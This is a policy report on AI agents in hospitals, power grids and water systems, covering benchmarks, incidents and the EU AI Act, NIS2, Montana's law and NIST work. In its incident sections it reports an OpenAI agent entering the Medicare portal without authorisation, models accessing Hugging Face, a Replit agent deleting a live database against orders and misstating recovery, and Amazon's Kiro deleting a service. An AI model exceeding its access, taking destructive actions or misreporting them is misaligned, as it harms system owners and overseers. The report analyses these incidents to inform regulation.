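In 2025 Jiang, Black and colleagues at Stanford released MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital records system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians. Half the tasks require an agent to find information, and half require it to change something, for example by ordering a test or a drug. The best model at the time, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the lookups but only 54% of the actions, or about 70% overall. In a follow-up study, a newer model with redesigned tools and instructions reached 91%.

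Today's models are much stronger, so these scores do not show how well a product bought in December 2026 would perform. The difference between looking up information and taking actions is more useful, because an operator pleased with a read-only assistant might expect too much of the same model once it could place orders. Access controls would not have stopped the wrong orders, because the agent had permission to place them.

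Errors already in a patient's record can also mislead a model. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 invented cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Depending on the model, 50–82% of the answers repeated the false detail or elaborated on it. A warning in the instructions reduced the average from 66% to 44%. The models had no tools, so this was not a test of agents, and newer models may well make fewer of these errors. But an agent that renews prescriptions from ward notes also needs to catch false details in them.

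Tests of AI agents for the grid have mostly measured whether they can use engineering software. Jia, Cui and Hug set 69 tasks using two power-system simulation tools. A system of cooperating agents that could look up the manuals and correct its own errors succeeded in 93% of attempts with one tool and 97% with the other. General-purpose models without that support had a success rate below 30% on the complex tasks.

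Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory had similar success in 2025 with GridMind, in which language models choose the analysis and conventional software does the calculations. It gave correct solutions on standard test networks with every language model they tried. Both results are encouraging for planning tools like the outage agent, but they are much weaker evidence about real-time work. An agent that sets up a calculation correctly can still suggest the wrong outage, and neither study simulated a control room during an emergency.

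There is less evidence on buildings and water. In 2023 Song and colleagues let GPT-4 control the heating and cooling of a simulated building, and it performed about as well as software trained specifically for the job. They measured comfort and energy use, which gives little evidence of how it would perform in an isolation room, where a brief loss of air pressure could spread an infection. Public tests of language-model agents on simulated water treatment are scarce.

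ASD's ACSC is sceptical of current methods for testing agents' security. Results can change with the scenario or with small differences in wording, and may capture only part of what happens in real use. The agencies consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" where such gaps remain. They want better test methods and more sharing of results.

Existing duties put little pressure on operators to test an agent's judgement or publish the flaws they find. A utility under NIS2 would struggle to justify using an untested agent to control dosing, but most American operators have no clear duty to test an agent's judgement, and an operator that discovers a flaw has no general duty to publish it. Vendors are best placed to run large tests because they can test once for all their customers, but they are also the companies least likely to be covered by the operators' duties.

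### The Australian Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for it, runs an online portal for Medicare statistics. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal and obtained public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

The agent belonged to an outside company. Services Australia had not bought it, and it was not doing any work for Medicare. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI explains that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for both the access and its response. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

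Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal.

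| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
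| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. The portal held statistics and was not used in anyone's treatment.

Human approval, an audit trail of the agent's decisions and a manual fallback would not have helped Services Australia, because it did not control the agent. It needed ordinary security, such as finding and fixing the weakness, noticing unusual activity and reading incoming reports promptly. In that respect the case supports the view that existing duties are the right ones, because they already require operators to defend themselves against other people's agents, even if they use no AI themselves.

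The case is much less reassuring about reporting. The 12- and 72-hour deadlines in Australia's critical infrastructure law apply to an asset's operator once it knows about an incident. Whether or not that law covered this portal, even a strict deadline of this kind could not have started for Services Australia before its staff read the email on day 84. OpenAI had known about the incident for at least 29 days when it sent that email.

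The agency had already acknowledged in its data breach plans that it had no legal power to make outside organisations share information when a breach affected the identifiers it issues, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The federal auditor recommended a duty on those organisations to tell the agency about such breaches. That recommendation concerned stolen Medicare numbers, and the OpenAI agent apparently took none, so the proposed duty might not have applied here. In both cases, though, the agency depends on an outsider to tell it what happened.

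### Other incidents

There has been another breach like the Medicare one. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned organisations that OpenAI models had accessed Hugging Face, an online library that AI researchers use, during a test of their maximum cyber capability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. As in the Medicare case, the people responsible for the agent worked at a developer, so an operator's duty to supervise its own software would not have applied.

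Incidents with an organisation's own AI are more relevant to the three hypothetical agents, and the clearest ones come from software companies. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Its output also wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service two months earlier, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and said that an engineer had broader access rights than intended.

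If Amazon is right, the outage is evidence that the existing duties are enough, because least privilege, a long-established control, would have prevented it. The Replit case supports the same conclusion, since the agent should not have had permission to delete a live database. Excess access would not explain what the dosing agent did in the storm, because that agent had only the access it needed.

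A case from English general practice is closer to that one. *Fortune* reported in 2025 that a London patient without diabetes was invited to diabetes screening after an AI tool put a false diagnosis in a summary of the patient's records. A member of staff noticed the mistake but saved the uncorrected version. A health service representative described it as human error. The tool only drafted text and nobody came to harm, but the incident involved no intruder and no excessive access rights. Duties to keep accurate records and give competent care covered the mistake, and network security duties barely applied.

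It is hard to find clear public cases of an operator's own language-model agent causing a power cut or making water unsafe. This may be because few operators have given agents that much authority. Many reporting rules also don't cover mistakes that involve no attacker, so the lack of public cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if operators had to report every serious error.

### Can regulators enforce the duties?

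Regulators check most operators only occasionally. NERC's rules call for an audit at least every three years of the main companies that run the grid, and a vendor might replace an agent's model several times between two audits. For its roadmap, NERC tried to score how consistently companies apply security controls and how well they would respond to an incident. Objective data were often unavailable, so it relied on expert judgement instead.

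In November 2024, the EPA's inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking-water systems, done without entering any of them, had found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which together served about 27 million people. The inspector general also noted that the EPA had no system of its own for utilities to report cyber incidents. Such a scan can find an exposed login page, but it cannot test whether an agent's limits are safe in a storm.

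Federal oversight of hospitals has been narrow too. In 2024 the HHS inspector general reviewed an earlier round of HIPAA audits and found that they had checked 8 of the law's 180 requirements. None of the eight concerned the Security Rule's physical or technical safeguards, which include access control and activity logs. The Office for Civil Rights still investigates breaches, but only after they have happened. Staff shortages make more frequent checks unlikely. CISA, which advises all three sectors, lost about a third of its workforce in 2025.

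Services Australia is an example of a large organisation with clear duties and weak practice. It holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reported that the auditors found the agency's privacy arrangements "fall short of its risk profile and emerging risks". The agency already had legal duties to protect that information, so adding another would not have been an obvious remedy.

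Weak enforcement is as much a problem for new duties as for old ones, because the same inspectors would have to check a rule about agents and would also need to learn how agents work. Some existing duties are fairly easy to enforce because the public can see the result. A regulator can establish that a city lost power or that chlorine fell below 0.2 mg/L without an expert in language models. Enforcement is hardest for the precautions that would have prevented those failures, such as having people really check an agent's proposals before approving them.

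### Which gaps are about AI?

Many of the gaps have little to do with AI. A water system outside section 1433 may have no duty to protect its pump controller from an intruder with a stolen password, let alone from a faulty agent. The obvious remedy is to extend a general security duty to more operators, which parts of the industry accept. In the American Public Power Association's *Comments of the Trade Associations* (2025), six electricity trade bodies supported FERC's proposal to approve stronger rules for low-impact systems. NERC wants to go further, but cautions against "layering new compliance requirements indiscriminately".

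General rules could also deal with some failures that agents make more likely. A duty to report any serious malfunction of a control system, whatever the cause, would cover a wrong dose set by an agent, a badly written program and a technician's mistake. It would let the 30 utilities learn from each other without anyone having to define an AI agent.

The remaining, smaller group of problems comes from the technology itself. A vendor can change an agent's behaviour without touching the operator's equipment. A log can be complete by ordinary standards and still omit what the agent read. An agent can pass every security test and still make poor decisions. Broad duties such as those in NIS2 probably cover all of these problems, at least where the harm could be serious, but operators and regulators have to work out how, case by case. The narrower American rules often do not cover them.

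The case for relying on existing duties is therefore much stronger in Hamburg than in a small Ohio town. The Hamburg utility's regulator could achieve a good deal by explaining what it expects of a dosing agent under Article 21. A utility in an Ohio town of 3,000 people must meet limits on what its water contains but has no federal duty to assess the system that controls the dose, so a regulator there has no equivalent text to explain.

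## Rules written for AI and what they would add

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will eventually give the Hamburg regulator a second text to work from. It sets duties on human oversight, logging and changes to a system, which NIS2 leaves to interpretation. But most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and an agent can control the chlorine in a city's water without being classified as high-risk. The nearest US equivalent is two sentences in a Montana law on the right to use computers.

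### Safety components in energy and water

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets such terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026).

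The infrastructure chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) defines high-risk systems narrowly. A system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, stopping a process from starting or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs, organises or optimises cost is excluded, as is software used solely for cybersecurity. The operator must also be one that its government has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, so the same product could be high-risk at one operator and not at another.

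Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how much authority it has. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk even if it changes nothing. Adding human approval does not take a system out of the category, because the Commission treats oversight as a duty that follows from classification. Providers can exempt some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the task is part of an agentic system whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than a preparatory task.

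The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because that system only "enriches" the operator's decisions. Human involvement cannot explain the difference, since the Commission says it has no effect on classification. A vendor selling the alarm-ranking assistant from the earlier example could cite either entry.

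The Commission also excludes a tool that warns a control room of impending outages, reasoning that a false warning does not cause an outage. That reasoning does not address missed warnings. If staff have come to rely on the tool and it fails to warn them, they may not shift load in time.

### How health systems become high-risk

The infrastructure category does not include hospitals. Their AI systems usually become high-risk through product law. This happens when the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions. Annex III separately lists systems for emergency patient triage.

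For products, the European Commission applies both halves of the definition of a safety component. Its example is software that makes a household appliance burn gas more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving gas is not a safety function.

For infrastructure, the Commission looks mainly at whether the system performs a protective function. An efficiency program in a household boiler could therefore be a safety component while a program that reduces a city's chlorine use is not. The Act's definition makes no such distinction, so a court might disagree with the Commission.

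### The three agents under the AI Act

Assume that all three agents work in the EU and that governments have identified the power and water companies as critical.

| Agent's task | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule outages and draft switching steps | Probably not | The vendor sells it as a check against unsafe switching |
| Set the chlorine target | Doubtful | Whether the agent or another device keeps the dose safe |
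| Renew prescriptions | Probably, as a medical device | The software only passes on a clinician's decision |
| Assign beds | Probably not | It decides which emergency patients go first |

The result for the outage agent is the least satisfying. A wrong switching step could kill a crew member, but the agent's purpose is to plan work, and choosing a convenient week for a repair is different from detecting that the line needs repair.

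The dosing agent's standing instruction, "keep disinfection adequate with the least chlorine", combines a safety purpose with a cost purpose. The Commission advises taking account of any backup that would prevent the harm. If the pump's controller rejects dangerous targets, the agent looks like a cost optimiser and probably falls outside the test. If the utility relies on the agent to raise the dose before a storm, the agent has a protective role, but it protects the people who drink the water more than it protects the pipes and tanks. That makes it hard to fit into a test about physical integrity.

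A utility can also take on a vendor's duties without intending to. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for designing and assessing it. For example, a vendor might sell a general-purpose assistant and clearly exclude safety uses. If a utility connects it to the plant and relies on it to prevent unsafe doses, the utility may have to do the risk management, technical documentation and assessment itself. But a vendor cannot shift this responsibility by excluding a use in its terms of service if its advertising promotes that use.

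### What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems

The Act requires human oversight but does not generally require a person to approve each action. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which led physicians in Biro's study to send faulty drafts. The operator, which the Act calls a "deployer", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act comes close to requiring approval of each action for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

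The Act requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, including with inputs designed to mislead the model, which should cover hidden instructions. But the Act does not specify segmentation or least privilege, so the Hamburg utility would still derive those requirements from NIS2.

The AI Act's logging rules are a clearer gain over existing duties. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor operation, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, about twice the 90 days that CIP-007 requires. The Act does not list every input that an agent's log must contain, but a log without the agent's sensor readings would be of little use for identifying a dosing risk.

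The provisions on change cover a case that the grid standards largely miss, in which a vendor replaces the model behind an agent without visibly changing the customer's server. If an unplanned change affects a high-risk system's compliance, the provider must assess the system again before supplying the new version, so a vendor could not assume that such a replacement was routine. Providers of infrastructure systems normally do this assessment themselves, which makes it weaker than an outside test.

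For rollback, the Act relies mostly on stopping and correcting the system. A provider that discovers a breach must fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but it does not expressly require an operator to keep an earlier version or practise running the plant by hand.

The incident rules apply whether or not there was an attack. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then has at most 15 days to report most incidents, ten days for a death and two for infrastructure disruption. The word "irreversible" could exclude a six-hour blackout that hurts nobody. Unsafe water is more likely to qualify as harm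 to health than as infrastructure disruption.

Providers must also collect and analyse information about their systems' performance after sale. If 30 utilities used the same high-risk dosing agent, the vendor would have to look for patterns that no single utility could see. This duty may be the Act's most useful addition to the operators' existing duties. The duty would not cover a cost optimiser that falls outside the high-risk category.

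The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty is more relevant to the Australian Medicare breach, where the developer knew about the intrusion long before the agency did. But a report to a regulator does not by itself warn the organisation whose system an agent has entered.

### Postponement to 2027 and 2028

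The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those in energy and water, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

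One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Until the other standards appear, each provider has to work out for itself what adequate logging or oversight means.

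Many agents installed before the deadline will be exempt for some time. McCann FitzGerald explains that a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though one used by a public authority must comply by August 2030. A pressure monitor that stays the same for ten years is more likely to remain exempt than an agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change will probably be one of the first disputes under these rules. A utility that buys an agent in 2027 should ask the vendor to state its position on this in writing.

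### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

Congress has not enacted an AI-specific duty for power, water or hospital operators. The most direct state rule is in Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025. The Act's main purpose is to limit regulation, and it lets the state restrict the lawful use of computers only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means.

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies when a critical AI system controls a facility "in whole or in part". The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI, but may do so after deploying the system. The section names no regulator to check the policy and no penalty for failing to write one.

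A plan "prepared under federal requirements" also counts as compliance. A Montana water utility could argue that its emergency plan under section 1433 satisfies the state rule, even if the plan barely mentions the agent. This provision avoids duplicate paperwork but may leave the state rule with almost no effect.

Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) narrows the rule further. A "critical" system is one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase the section does not define. The definition excludes preparatory tasks, and also natural-language tools that answer questions or make recommendations, if an acceptable use policy bars unlawful content. The alarm assistant would probably not be covered. The dosing agent is more likely to be covered because it changes the dose itself, though a lawyer could dispute whether a change of 0.1 milligrams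 is consequential.

The bill was much stronger when introduced. That version (Montana Legislature, 2025) required operators to review and test a policy that included a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), it also required the ability to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that requirement before passage. It would have expressly required even a small-town waterworks to have a manual fallback, which section 1433 does not.

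SB 833, a California bill of the same year, would have required people to monitor AI in state-run critical infrastructure in real time and approve its planned actions before it carried them out. It did not become law that year. Approving every action would have been difficult because of the limits on reviewers' attention and speed discussed earlier.

Other state laws concern particular professions or the companies that develop AI. Texas requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, which affects clinical tools but not bed assignment. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not set rules for how a hospital or utility runs an agent.

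### NIST's work on agents

NIST has several relevant projects, all voluntary and most at an early stage. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile of NIST's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators give vendors requirements that engineers can act on. Its topics include predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and testing. One example is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully and alerts its human supervisors. The note describes what the profile will cover but does not yet specify any controls.

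NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the work closest to an auditor's checklist. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use. NIST proposed the project in August 2025, with separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. It released an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but the project page, last updated on 20 October, has no draft for agents. NIST renamed the project in that update because a September executive order directed federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

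NIST is also studying how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. Its February 2026 paper on the subject drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Better standards could help a hospital distinguish its agent's actions from a ward manager's without designing its own system.

These documents will not bind operators by themselves, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence supervisors and procurement. Montana's statute already names NIST's AI framework. Once finished, an overlay for agents could fairly quickly affect what regulators consider reasonable, but it will give operators little help in December 2026 if it is still unfinished.

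| Source | Approval | Access | Logging | Stopping and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Competent oversight, but not approval of every action | Protection against manipulation | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Ability to stop; provider must correct faults |
| Montana, as enacted | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
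| Montana, as introduced | Return to human control | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Shutdown and tested fallback |
| NIST's planned work on agents | Voluntary guidance on oversight | Identity and permissions | Controls not yet published | Fail-safe operation planned as a topic |

### The case for AI-specific duties

The European Commission's policy page *AI Act* defends the Commission's approach on the grounds that existing law is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". Its main example is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The Commission is thinking of hiring and public benefits, but a utility may also need to know what misled its agent so it can prevent the same mistake.

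Supporters of AI-specific rules can also point to harm that occurs without an attacker, which NIS2 covers only in general terms. The AI Act deals directly with malfunctions, competent oversight and incidents that involve no intrusion. This should make the rules clearer for operators, but it helps less if they cannot tell whether their agent is a safety component.

The best reason to have AI-specific rules is that they can impose duties on suppliers. A law can require a vendor to test a new model on a hundred storms, or to disclose failures at other plants, whoever the buyer is. A waterworks with three plant operators could rarely negotiate those terms in a contract.

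### The case against them

Opponents often object to duplication, as the American Hospital Association did in its letter to the White House. European manufacturers have already won a concession on this ground. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the Digital Omnibus deal spared AI in machinery from dual regulation under the AI Act and machinery law after lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The objection is persuasive where two laws require the same test or report, but weaker for a vendor's model update, which many existing rules do not clearly cover.

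Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's Act, objects to AI regulation more generally. MultiState quotes him blaming other states' rules on "fear-mongering" and calling them unfair to business. But his Act treats a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling government interest. He and supporters of the stronger bill therefore disagree partly about how much to require, and whether a written policy is worth much without a tested way to turn the system off.

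AI rules can also age quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. They then amended the Act before its main high-risk duties had applied. The Act provides for annual reviews of the high-risk list, and the Commission can add uses to it without a new law. But a duty to keep a tested fallback would need less updating than a definition of an agent, because the plant has to keep working whatever kind of software fails.

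The burden on small utilities is harder to answer. The Commission's draft spares operators that governments have not identified as critical, which saves them work but leaves their customers without the Act's high-risk protections. Putting more of the duty on vendors would reduce the conflict between these two effects. The Commission notes that vendors may meet the high-risk requirements anyway, whatever their customers' status, and that operators may demand such products when they buy. A small waterworks could ask for the same version that Hamburg buys, but nothing in the draft obliges the vendor to sell it at a price the waterworks can afford.
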